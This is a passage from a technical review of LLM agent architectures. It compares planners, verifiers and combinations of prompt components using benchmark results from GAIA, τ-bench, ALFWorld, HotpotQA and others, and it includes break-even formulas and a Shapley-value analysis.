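cost of instability = k × planning frequency × (1 − average plan quality)

where k is a constant and quality runs from 0 to 1. At the same planning frequency, plans with a quality of 0.5 cause five times as much instability as plans with a quality of 0.9. The rule is a way of thinking about the problem, and their agents never calculate these terms. Simply telling a model to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, as models tended to plan either every time or never.

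*PilotRL* (2025) reports the opposite result for a Llama-3.1-8B model in BabyAI, a simple navigation game. Updating the plan every five steps instead of every step reduced success by 14.96%. But this model was trained to update its plan at every step, which may explain the drop. Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, had no special training in planning.

Revising a plan during a task does not always work better than keeping it fixed. Oota and colleagues also built executors that force the agent to follow its plan, either as first written or with the remaining steps revised after each result. Revision gave the higher success rate in 7 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. It helped all three models on the household tasks, but only one of the three on software repairs.

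### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace compared two scaffolds, planner-then-executor and planner-actor-rater, with a ReAct loop on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. All three ran in Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Starace registered the design and predictions before collecting the data.

The questions came from the two easier of GAIA's three levels, with 53 at Level 1 and 86 at Level 2. Five models attempted each question three times with each scaffold. Of the 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished. Most of the unfinished attempts came from a software fault that affected only Anthropic's models in the two planning scaffolds, and the table leaves out the 314 attempts with this fault. Each cell gives the share of correct answers and the estimated cost per correct answer.

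| Model and level | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Level 1 | 45.9%, $0.40 | 48.3%, $0.29 | 23.4%, $0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Level 1 | 66.0%, $0.44 | 78.9%, $0.67 | 79.5%, $0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Level 1 | 83.0%, $0.24 | 80.7%, $0.50 | 83.6%, $0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Level 1 | 78.6%, $0.25 | 83.0%, $0.25 | 84.3%, $0.14 |
| GPT-5.5, Level 1 | 81.1%, $0.34 | 84.3%, $0.20 | 84.9%, $0.17 |
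| Claude Haiku 4.5, Level 2 | 31.4%, $0.83 | 50.7%, $0.55 | 24.5%, $0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Level 2 | 52.3%, $0.82 | 74.4%, $0.97 | 71.0%, $0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Level 2 | 55.8%, $0.57 | 83.7%, $0.75 | 82.4%, $0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Level 2 | 69.4%, $0.49 | 75.2%, $0.41 | 86.0%, $0.23 |
| GPT-5.5, Level 2 | 76.4%, $0.51 | 77.9%, $0.51 | 82.2%, $0.29 |

The largest gap within one model was 28 points, for Opus at Level 2. Counting the faulty attempts as wrong answers shrinks the gap to 14 points. This probably understates how well the planning scaffolds perform, since the fault had nothing to do with planning. But excluding those attempts may overstate it, because the fault tended to occur in long attempts, which were probably on harder questions.

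Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Anthropic's models fit this prediction at Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive. A statistical model covering both levels confirmed that the scaffolds' effects differed between models, but not in the predicted direction, and Starace rejected the prediction. The rejection was based mainly on Opus's results. The other two leading models had smaller Level 2 gaps than Haiku, at 17 points for Gemini and 6 for GPT-5.5.

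The benefit of planner-actor-rater over ReAct varied more with model family than with model strength. At Level 2, the gain was 19 to 28 points for Anthropic's three models, compared with 6 points for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5, which are both too small to distinguish from chance.

However, the ReAct agent had different tools. It had to operate a web browser page by page, while the planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. The search tool used the model provider's own search service where possible, so the advantage for Anthropic's models could come partly from better search. The difference in tools may also explain why ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt at Level 2, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor.

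The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, so comparing them is cleaner. At both levels, Haiku was about half as accurate with planner-then-executor as with planner-actor-rater. Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor's fixed plan at Level 2, and at lower cost. The other differences were small enough to be due to chance. A weak model may need to revise its plan, or may need a rater to reject its poor answers, but the experiment can't separate these explanations because planner-actor-rater includes both.

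Starace also expected planner-then-executor to help especially with questions that had an attached document, such as a spreadsheet or PDF, because reading a file seemed to require an orderly sequence of steps. The prediction failed. Of ten combinations of model and level, only Opus at Level 1 supported it, and that result disappeared when the faulty attempts were excluded. Four combinations showed the opposite. There were only 16 such questions, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all ten of those at Level 2 correctly with ReAct, so a planner could not raise their scores there.

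All the models ran with their reasoning modes off to limit costs. A model that reasons before it acts can do some of its own planning, so a separate planner might add less in normal use. The dollar figures are estimates from token counts and list prices. For Sonnet at Level 2, planner-actor-rater was the most accurate of the three scaffolds but also the most expensive per correct answer.

### A planner that directs other agents

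In a third design, the planner never calls tools itself. It gives subtasks to executors, reads their reports and decides what to do next. The planner's context stays short because the raw tool results remain with the executors, but the planner can use only the details they report.

Oota and colleagues' hierarchical executor works this way. The table compares it with their other designs, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

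| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in context | Enforced fixed plan | Enforced revised plan | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% | 53.7% |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% |

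The hierarchical design had the highest success rate of the five on three of the four benchmarks. Directing the workers and combining their reports takes extra model calls, so some of the improvement may come from this extra computation.

Repeated attempts can also inflate the apparent benefit of matching the type of plan to the task. On the household tasks, choosing whichever of the three enforced designs (fixed, revised or hierarchical) solved each task would have given a success rate of 89.8%, while retrying the hierarchical design three times reached 96.3%.

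*HTAA* (Hybrid Toolset Agentization & Adaptation), by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to large sets of tools. The team, from a Chinese university and the ride-hailing company DiDi, wanted to automate checks on places in DiDi's map data, such as whether a business had closed or moved. A check takes about ten tool calls on average, using tools such as map services, web searches and phone calls.

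HTAA combines related tools as follows:

1. A language model scores each tool by how often agents use it, how relevant it is and how likely a planner is to make mistakes with it. Tools above a threshold become candidates for grouping.
2. The developers group tools that do similar jobs, such as several sources of information about the same place.
3. Each group becomes an "agent tool". Behind it, another model (GPT-5.2 in the experiments) calls the individual tools and summarizes their results.
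4. Simple, predictable tools stay as they are, because an extra model would only add delay and variation.
5. The planner chooses among the agent tools and the remaining simple tools.

When three map services give different addresses for a restaurant, the planner makes one call and reads one summary, so it has fewer choices to make and less text to process. But if the summary gives only the most common address, the planner can't detect that the sources disagreed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this loss of detail as a limitation.

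They also trained a small planner, Qwen3-8B, to work with the agent tools. They had records of past checks with the correct verdicts, but no examples of the tool calls that would lead to them. So they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 each case with its verdict and had it work out a series of calls that supported the verdict. This is easier than solving the case from scratch, but the explanations read like justifications of a known answer. Gemini 3 Flash then rewrote the reasoning as if the answer were unknown, leaving the calls and results unchanged. They trained the planner on about 5,000 of these examples and kept the tools and the models behind them fixed.

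On the company's own test, the untrained Qwen3-8B was right in 32.3% of cases with ordinary tools and 33.8% with agent tools. Training raised these figures to 50.7% and 53.9%, so most of the improvement came from training. After training, the agent tools added about 3 points, or 21 cases if the test has 657, as the percentages imply. Each figure comes from a single run, so this difference could be due to chance.

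Agent tools affected the other models very differently, though none of them received this training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 21.9% to 35.1%, DeepSeek's chat model stayed at 34.9%, and xLAM-2-8B, which is specialized for tool use, fell slightly. On 200 simulated tasks that each took about nine rounds of tool calls, the gains ranged from half a point to 10 points.

GPT-5.2 ran the agent tools, so a small planner also had help from a much stronger model. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the size of the model running the tools, even when the planner stayed the same. They report that HTAA reduced token use by 15% to 51%, but don't state whether this counts the tokens GPT-5.2 used.

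The company uses the system for tens of thousands of checks a day. It handles 84.5% of them automatically, compared with 30% for an earlier rule-based system. Huang and colleagues don't report its accuracy in deployment, which is a serious gap because the trained planner was wrong in almost half of the test cases.

### When planning ahead can pay

Planning ahead is most promising when most of the steps are known before work starts. This was true of the map checks, for which staff had already worked out a routine. The simulated household tasks also follow a few patterns, such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it somewhere. Forcing agents to follow a fixed plan improved success on the household tasks for all three models Oota and colleagues tested. It lowered success for two of the three on WebArena, where the next step often depends on what a page contains.

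Having many tools can be a reason to use a planner, but only if something narrows the choice first. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a strong model planning from a long list will often pick the wrong tools. Grouping the tools, as HTAA does, is one way to shorten the list.

Planners have less to plan in customer service. When the customer with the office chair first writes, the planner doesn't have the order number or the order's status. It could write "identify the customer, look up the order, check the rules", but the shop's policy already requires the agent to do this. A more specific plan would be a guess that the customer's next message might prove wrong. A planner that ran again after every message would do much the same job as IRMA's checklist of rules. A planner is more useful when a customer makes several requests at once and their sequence matters, as with the return and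 the exchange.

Evidence on such conversations is mixed. Sun and colleagues report that refining plans with guidance from their benchmark improved execution on 200 τ²-bench tasks for all three models tested, although it also gave them an extra round of computation. Saeidi and colleagues' selection method chose a planner on ACEBench, but the average effect of planning across combinations of components has been negative.

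## Verifiers

A verifier works later than a planner, which works before most of the facts are available. By the time the verifier runs, the base agent has read the records and is about to change them or has just changed them. When the verifier rejects an action, it usually gives a reason.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a verifier worked as intended. A customer wanted to cancel a basic economy ticket for a full refund and claimed to have booked it 10 hours earlier. The reservation record showed an older date, but the agent tried to issue the refund anyway. The verifier rejected this because the policy allows such refunds after 24 hours only if the customer has insurance. The agent then explained the rule and, when the customer insisted, passed the conversation to a human, which was the correct outcome.

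### Checking before or after an action

A check before an action usually works like this:

1. The base agent proposes a tool call, and the program holds it back.
2. The verifier reads the call, along with whatever else the developer gives it, and accepts or rejects it.
3. If the verifier accepts the call, the program runs it.
4. If the verifier rejects the call, the program sends the reason to the base agent, which can revise the call, ask the customer a question or refuse the request.
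5. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a proposal or the agent reaches a limit on retries.

The developer has to decide what happens when the limit on rejections is reached. Sah and colleagues' program runs the last proposal after three rejections so that the conversation can continue. A company with real customers would probably prefer to block the action and call in a human.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) distinguishes two ways an action can fail. In a clean failure, the system refuses the action or the action doesn't apply, so the agent can try something else. In a silent failure, the action changes the wrong thing and nothing signals an error. A check before the action can turn a silent failure into a clean one, even if the agent never completes the task.

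A check after the action has more information because it can use the tool's result. It suits work the agent can redo, such as answering a research question. The rater in Starace's planner-actor-rater scaffold, for example, sends back answers it rates as inadequate. If the agent has wrongly cancelled a customer's flight, a later check can report the mistake, but the agent may not be able to undo it.

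In self-reflection, the base model reviews its own work. Two well-known methods from 2023 are Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its output, and Reflexion, in which an agent writes comments on its attempts and uses them as feedback. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites earlier evidence that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. The model may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Saeidi and colleagues' self-reflection baseline also had mixed results on τ-bench.

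A separate verifier can do better than self-review by the agent, even when both run on the same model. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, compared the two using GPT-5.4 on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-Bench. Without any check, the agent solved 23 tasks in every one of four runs. When it reviewed each proposed change itself, using the policy and a checklist, it solved 25. When a separate call to the same model did the review with the same policy and checklist, it solved 29. The two kinds of review differ by only four tasks, and the study tried just one way of prompting the self-check.

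### What a verifier can read

A verifier can only enforce a rule if it has the information that the rule depends on. Kang and colleagues divided the airline's policy into 43 requirements and sorted them by what a verifier would need to read:

| Information needed | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the proposed call | 14 | A reservation has at most five passengers |
| An earlier tool result | 10 | The cabin can't change once the customer has flown part of the trip |
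| The dialogue | 15 | The customer has confirmed the details of the change |
| Both the dialogue and a tool result | 4 | The reason for a cancellation is one that the customer's insurance covers |

A verifier therefore cannot catch some errors from the call alone. Suppose an agent makes 100 identical booking calls, and the customer confirmed only 50 of them. A verifier given only the call must accept or reject all 100, so it will be wrong about 50 either way.

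Kang and colleagues express this as a theorem. Let q be the probability that a call complies with the policy, given the call and everything that came before it. If a verifier that sees only the call estimates this probability, its smallest possible average squared error is

average of q × (1 − q) + average variance of q among identical calls

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the extra error from leaving the history out. In the booking example, q is 1 for half of the calls and 0 for the other half, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.25. A stronger model can't reduce the second term if it is still given only the call.

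They also removed the dialogue from a working verifier while leaving the policy and tool results in place. Four runs of the 26 airline tasks that require the agent to change something gave 104 attempts. With the dialogue, the agent succeeded in 26% of these attempts, and without it in none, because the verifier couldn't establish that the customer had agreed to anything. On the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse, where even a verifier that rejects everything would score very well, the success rate rose slightly without the dialogue, from 96% to 99%.

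The policy text mattered too. When the verifier had the dialogue and a checklist but not the policy, success on tasks that required a change fell from 44% to 29%. The checklist, written by a language model, contained mistakes. For example, it gave one free baggage allowance as three bags when the policy allowed four. A verifier that can read the policy might notice such an error.

A verifier also has to trust some sources more than others. In the refund example, the customer's claim about the booking conflicted with the record. In their basic instructions, Kang and colleagues tell the verifier to trust values from tool results over values the customer has only claimed. Tool results can also mislead. Jeffries found that models accepted false answers because the tool's output did not state its own limits.

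### An example from ACEBench

Saeidi and colleagues illustrate their planner and verifier with a task from ACEBench in which a user wants to send Frank an invitation to lunch. The base model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The verifier returned PASS or RECHECK after each of the agent's steps, and a RECHECK came with a suggested fix:

1. The planner listed four steps: log in to the device, send the message, ask about a reminder and finish.
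2. The agent logged in, and the verifier returned PASS.
3. The agent tried to send the message with "User" as the sender's name. The verifier returned PASS, but the tool reported that Wi-Fi was off.
4. The agent turned on Wi-Fi (PASS) and tried again. The verifier returned RECHECK and suggested retrying the message, which the agent had just done. The tool then reported a full inbox.
5. The agent asked which message to delete, and the user chose the oldest. The agent found it and deleted it. All three steps received a PASS.
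6. The agent sent the message again, still from "User", and received another PASS. The tool replied that the sender or receiver did not exist.
7. The agent asked the user to confirm both names. The verifier returned RECHECK and suggested asking for the names.
8. The user gave the sender's name as Grace. The agent sent the message from Grace to Frank, and the task succeeded.

Without the planner and verifier, the agent met the same obstacles and the same error about the names. It then asked only for the recipient's name. The user repeated that it was Frank and later offered a phone number and an email address. The agent kept trying but never corrected the sender.

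Saeidi and colleagues present the example as evidence that a planner and a verifier are enough to solve such a task. The successful run differed at the decisive step, where the agent asked about both names. But the agent asked before the verifier suggested it, and the earlier RECHECK also recommended something the agent had already done. The verifier had twice passed a call with the wrong sender, an error it could hardly have recognized because nobody had mentioned Grace. The better question could have come from the planner's text or from chance, and a single run of each version can't show which. For this model, Saeidi and colleagues' own selection method chose the planner alone.

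The verifier in this example also could not stop any action, so the tool ran the second attempt to send the message despite the RECHECK.

### When a verifier raises the success rate

A verifier helps when it corrects more wrong actions than it spoils right ones. For a task that depends on one action, the balance involves five quantities:

- p, the chance that the agent's proposed action is right
- d, the share of wrong actions that the verifier catches
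- r, the chance that the agent succeeds after the verifier catches a wrong action
- f, the share of right actions that the verifier rejects by mistake
- h, the chance that the agent then fails to complete a right action that the verifier rejected

Without a verifier, the success rate is p. With one, the agent gains (1 − p) × d × r from corrected mistakes and loses p × f × h from spoiled right actions, so

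change in success = (1 − p)dr − pfh

The following figures are hypothetical. They assume a verifier that catches 70% of wrong actions (d = 0.7) and rejects 10% of right ones (f = 0.1). The agent recovers from 30% of justified rejections (r = 0.3) and loses 20% of the right actions that the verifier rejects (h = 0.2).

| Out of 1,000 proposed actions | Agent right 60% of the time | Agent right 95% of the time |
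|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 400 | 50 |
| Wrong actions caught | 280 | 35 |
| Successes gained | 84 | 10.5 |
| Right actions | 600 | 950 |
| Right actions rejected | 60 | 95 |
| Successes lost | 12 | 19 |
| Change in success | +7.2 points | about −0.9 points |

The same verifier helps the weaker agent and slightly harms the stronger one, which makes few mistakes to correct and many right proposals to reject. Setting the change to zero gives the break-even point:

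p = dr / (dr + fh) = 0.21 / 0.23, or about 0.91

In practice, r and h depend on the agent as well as the verifier. A weak agent makes more errors for the verifier to catch, but it may be unable to use the verifier's advice.

The formula also leaves out the harm done by wrong actions. In the right-hand column, the verifier lowers the success rate but cuts the number of wrong actions that take effect from 50 to 15, assuming the failed revisions do no harm. A company might accept that trade for refunds and cancellations.

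Measured values can be better than the illustrative ones. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a safety benchmark that runs agents on common development platforms, reports that its trial guardrails recovered 19.9% of failures, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. If these figures correspond to dr and f, the break-even point is above 97%, even if the agent loses every correct action that a guardrail rejects.

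### Why state-changing actions matter most

Checking every step takes more compute and gives a verifier more chances to reject a correct step. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues for checking only actions that change something, such as cancellations or refunds. In its τ-bench data, these actions made up 14% to 18% of the steps.

One study compared each attempt with a successful reference attempt at the same task and counted how many more or fewer state-changing actions it contained. It did the same for lookups and other actions that change nothing. A logistic regression then estimated how each difference affected the odds of success. For GPT-5, Qwen3-Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4, each extra or missing state-changing action cut the odds by 87% to 96% on airline tasks and by 55% to 92% on retail tasks. An extra or missing lookup cut them by 1% to 19%.

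For example, an agent with an 80% chance of success has odds of 4 to 1. With GPT-5's airline estimates, one extra or missing state-changing action reduces that chance to about 34%, and one extra or missing lookup to about 79%.

This gap is so large partly because τ-bench scores the final state of the database. An unnecessary cancellation will almost always fail the task, while an unnecessary lookup can't change the database. Checks are still most useful on actions that change the database, because a lookup error causes harm mainly by leading to a wrong change.

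In Cuadron and colleagues' scaffold, the customer does part of the verifying. When the agent proposes a state-changing call, an auxiliary model describes the call in plain language and asks the customer to confirm it. The scaffold also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and removes less relevant parts of the history. In one example, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, and the agent is about to cancel the flight instead. When asked to confirm the cancellation, the customer decides to keep the booking unchanged.

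They tested the scaffold on τ-bench after correcting wrong reference answers and vague instructions in the benchmark. On airline tasks, the average success rate rose from 58.5% to 78.2% for Qwen3-Thinking, from 72.1% to 80.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 78.9% to 82.0% for GPT-5. On retail tasks, Qwen3-Thinking gained almost 11 points, GPT-5 gained less than 2, and Claude lost about 1. For Qwen3-Thinking on airline tasks, the reminders and the customer's confirmation each added about 10 points when used without the other.

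A customer can confirm that they want an action, but not that the policy allows it. The simulated customer in these tests could also check the request against written instructions, while real people may agree to a summary without reading it closely.

### Verifiers around two weak agents

Sah and colleagues tested verifiers around two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench. Each model ran in three architectures:

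- **Tool calling:** the model acts directly, with no planner or verifier.
- **Triad:** a planner chooses the next step, an actor proposes the action, and a verifier checks it against the plan and some general rules.
- **Triad-Safety:** the same three roles, but the verifier also receives specific policy rules, such as when the agent must confirm a customer's identity.

The same model played all three roles. Each of the 165 tasks was run three times for every combination of two models and three architectures, giving 2,970 conversations. An audit program also searched each conversation for policy violations, including missing identity checks, changes made without the customer's approval, and details that came from neither the customer nor the records. Each table cell gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the share completed without any such violation.

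| Model and domain | Tool calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7%, 0.0% | 25.3%, 0.7% | 23.3%, 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2%, 0.0% | 20.0%, 0.0% | 21.5%, 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7%, 0.7% | 26.0%, 5.3% | 25.3%, 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9%, 2.6% | 5.5%, 4.4% | 5.5%, 2.9% |

The verifiers made little difference to the overall success rate, and safe success stayed below 5% in all but one setting. The two architectures with verifiers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as plain tool calling. Sah and colleagues call this overhead the verifier tax, although the planner accounts for some of it.

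Sah and colleagues report that verification intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, with the highest share for GPT-OSS-20B in retail. They sometimes describe this figure as 94% of conversations, but their results section defines it as the share of non-compliant proposals that the verifier caught. The verifier intervened in only about half of that model's retail conversations.

Even as a share of proposals, the figure is hard to reconcile with the audit, which found invented or ungrounded details in 94% of the same model's retail conversations. The verifier and the audit probably applied different standards. The verifier had instructions to approve any lookup used to identify a customer, while the audit also counted invented details in those lookups. Sah and colleagues recommend a program that checks whether each detail appeared earlier in the conversation or the records. Such a program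 could catch these errors more reliably.

They also report that agents rarely recovered after the verifier rejected an action. When the verifier intervened under Triad-Safety, GPT-OSS-20B went on to complete 21% of airline tasks, and GLM-4-9B completed 6% of retail tasks. In retail, no agent recovered from a rejection on safety grounds, though GPT-OSS-20B had only three such cases.

These low recovery rates are weak evidence that rejections caused the failures, because the agents failed most tasks anyway. GPT-OSS-20B completed 23% of all airline tasks with the same architecture. Across both models and domains, conversations with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for conversations with neither a rejection nor a tool error.

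More retries would not have helped. Over 95% of rejections led to an accepted revision or some other change of course, with no second rejection in a row. In the 28 conversations that reached the limit of three, the verifier gave the same reason each time and the agent failed to act on it. Only one of those 28 succeeded.

### A verifier that reads the dialogue

Kang and colleagues' verifier, PolicyGuard, checks only calls to tools that can change the records. Before deployment, a language model turns the policy into a checklist for each of these tools. During a conversation, the verifier reads the proposed call, the policy, the checklist and the dialogue, including earlier tool results. It marks each item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it explains in one to three sentences what is missing and what the agent should do next, such as offering travel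 insurance before making a booking.

The table gives pass^4 on the airline tasks, where the verifier always ran on the same model as the base agent. It also includes ToolGuard, an earlier system made of program code that has access to the call but not the dialogue.

| Base agent | No verifier | ToolGuard | Verifier with policy only | Verifier with policy and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 48% | 58% |
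| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 74% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 50% | 60% |

The full version added 6 to 12 points. Statistical tests on the three models together support an improvement, but the results for each model are less certain. The evidence that the checklist itself helps is weak, despite the larger gains in the last column.

The verifier barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's average success, which was 69.5% with it and 70.0% without it. It mainly made the agent more consistent, as IRMA did for GPT-4o in retail.

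ToolGuard's results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 show how mistaken rejections can harm a strong agent. It blocked 79% of the agent's attempts to change a record. Of the 26 tasks that required a change, the agent solved 13 in all four runs without ToolGuard but only 5 with it. With PolicyGuard, which blocked 37% of attempts, the agent solved 15. After a PolicyGuard rejection, the agent could often supply the missing step and try again, so it lost a few turns rather than failing the task.

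### Why the results differ

Across the three models, PolicyGuard added 15 consistently solved tasks, and in 13 of them the agent should refuse the customer's request. Refusal tasks favor a verifier because blocking the wrong action is enough to leave the database correct. For these tasks, r in the formula is close to 1, which raises the break-even point from 91% to 97% if the other illustrative values stay the same.

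The gains almost disappeared where the verifier had less to block. In retail and in telecom, the number of tasks GPT-5.4 solved in all four runs rose by only one out of 114, a gain of less than 1 point. Only seven retail tasks required a refusal, and the agent already handled six of them consistently. In telecom, many of the decisive actions take place on the customer's phone, and PolicyGuard doesn't check the agent's instructions to the customer.

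The agent also has to be able to act on a rejection. Sah and colleagues' models usually failed the task with or without a verifier, so a correct objection often didn't change the outcome. But a smaller model can still benefit. With GPT-5.4-mini as both agent and verifier, PolicyGuard raised airline pass^4 from 20% to 36%. A small verifier can also help a larger agent. GPT-5.4-mini added 6 points when it checked GPT-5.4, half as much as GPT-5.4 added when it checked itself in a separate call.

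The two papers define success differently, which exaggerates the contrast between them. Sah and colleagues' safe success rate excludes any conversation with a violation, while Kang and colleagues use the benchmark's ordinary score, which depends mainly on the final database. Kang and colleagues also looked for skipped lookups in tasks that required a change. With PolicyGuard, the share of changes made after skipping a required lookup fell from 34% to 29% for GPT-5.4 and from 15% to 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of PolicyGuard's successes would therefore probably fail a stricter audit.

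Finally, a verifier needs the power to stop an action. The policy advisor in Yang and Shi's customer service team could only answer questions from the orchestrator. With OpenAI's two models, the orchestrator consulted it in just 7 to 21 of the 150 conversations in each domain. Across 1,950 conversations per design, the team changed the database 43 times when it should have left it alone, and the single agent did so 55 times, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yang and Shi outlined a version in which the advisor could veto actions and messages but did not test it.

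A veto over the agent's messages would cover a gap in PolicyGuard, which checks only tool calls. An agent could promise a customer a refund that the policy forbids, and the verifier would intervene only when the agent tried to issue the refund.

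## What happens when components are combined

A memory module and a verifier that each help on their own may not help more together, because they may do the same job twice or give the base agent conflicting advice. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, calls it cross-component interference whenever adding a component to a set lowers the score. To find out how often this happens, Liu tested every combination of five common components.

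### All 32 combinations

Each component was a block of text in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the task. On question answering, the five blocks were:

- planning, which told the model to work out before each action what it still needed to know and how to find it
- tools, which defined commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer
- memory, which told the model to keep track of confirmed facts, past searches and missing information
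- structured reasoning, which asked for the evidence, the gaps, a chain of reasoning and the next step
- reflection, which asked the model after each result whether it was any closer to an answer

Each of the five blocks can be present or absent, which gives 32 combinations. Liu ran all of them with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model could take at most four steps per question and write at most 256 tokens per step.

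The GSM8K score is the share of correct answers. The HotpotQA score is F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. If the reference is "New York City", the answer "New York" has an F1 of 0.8, because both of its words are correct but it leaves out one of the three in the reference.

On HotpotQA, the 16 combinations with tools scored between 0.142 and 0.284, and the 16 without tools scored between 0 and 0.099. The combination with only tools scored highest. Because the best of 32 results is partly luck, Liu repeated 16 of the combinations with ten random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). The table gives the paper's reported averages.

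| Components | Average F1 | p-value against tools alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.233 | |
| Tools, memory | 0.227 | 0.679 |
| Tools, planning | 0.222 | 0.365 |
| Tools, reasoning, reflection | 0.220 | 0.450 |
| Tools, reasoning | 0.215 | 0.364 |
| Tools, reflection | 0.193 | 0.008 |
| Tools, memory, reflection | 0.193 | 0.011 |
| Tools, planning, reasoning | 0.181 | 0.001 |
| Tools, planning, memory, reasoning | 0.181 | 0.016 |
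| All five | 0.177 | 0.023 |
| Tools, planning, reasoning, reflection | 0.170 | 0.001 |

Tools alone scored 0.056, or 32%, higher than all five components together, and scored higher with eight of the ten seeds. Every addition lowered the average score, but four of the ten differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

A different combination did best on GSM8K. Tools with reasoning and reflection scored 0.43, compared with 0.24 for all five components and 0.22 for tools alone. Adding memory to the best combination barely changed the score (0.42). These figures come from a single run, and the p-value of 0.010 for its lead over all five components doesn't account for Liu having picked it from 32 candidates.

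### Shapley values

When a component's effect depends on which others are present, developers can measure its contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. It averages the change in performance from adding the component over every order in which a developer could add the components.

Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks on its own, 50 with a planner, 60 with a verifier and 55 with both. There are two orders to consider:

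| Order | Planner adds | Verifier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planner first | +10 | +5 |
| Verifier first | −5 | +20 |
| Average | +2.5 | +12.5 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They sum to 15, the difference between using both components and using neither. The planner's value is positive, yet the best choice is the verifier alone. A Shapley value is an average over sets, including sets that nobody would use, so a developer can't use it to choose a set.

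For n components, the general formula is

value of component i = sum over all sets S without i of [ s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where s is the number of components in S and v is the score. With five components there are 16 sets to which a developer could add planning. The formula amounts to averaging planning's effect over sets of the same size, and then averaging the five results. Liu's scores for the full HotpotQA run give:

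| Components already present | Number of sets | Average effect of adding planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.037 |
| 1 | 4 | −0.058 |
| 2 | 6 | −0.032 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.017 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.003 |

The average of the last column is −0.029, which is planning's Shapley value. Planning lowered the score in 15 of the 16 sets. The values for all five components were:

| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
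| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

The ten-seed averages support the result for planning but not the one for memory, whose negative value was not statistically significant. Three pairs of sets in the first table differ only in planning, and the set with planning scored lower in all three, by 0.011 to 0.050. In the four pairs that differ only in memory, adding memory changed the score by between −0.006 and +0.007.

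The value for tools is probably too high, because the tool block also contained the command for submitting answers. Without that block, the model could reach the right answer but fail to give it in a form the scoring program recognized. On GSM8K, the five Shapley values sum to 0.24, the score with all five components, so the model must have scored about zero with none of them. Liu acknowledges that the missing command partly explains such scores.

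Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had already applied Shapley values to agents with planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules in *Who's the MVP?*. They ran all 16 combinations of a weak or stronger model in each role but never removed a module, so their values measure the benefit of using a better planner rather than adding one.

### Adding components one at a time

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten components give 1,024 combinations. The usual shortcut is to add the component that helps most, then repeat until no addition helps. This fails when two components help only together, because neither helps enough alone to be added first.

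On the airline tasks, IRMA's three modules seem to help GPT-4o only in combination. None made it more consistent when used alone, but the full set did best, so a developer adding one module at a time would have stopped before reaching the full set.

Liu uses GSM8K as an example of how adding components one at a time can miss the best set. Tools alone scored 0.22, while the best set, which adds two components, scored 0.43. Liu claims that adding any single component to tools lowers the score, so a step-by-step search would stop at 0.22. But the paper's results contradict this, because tools with reflection scored 0.33. The search would have added reflection, then reasoning, and apparently found the best set.

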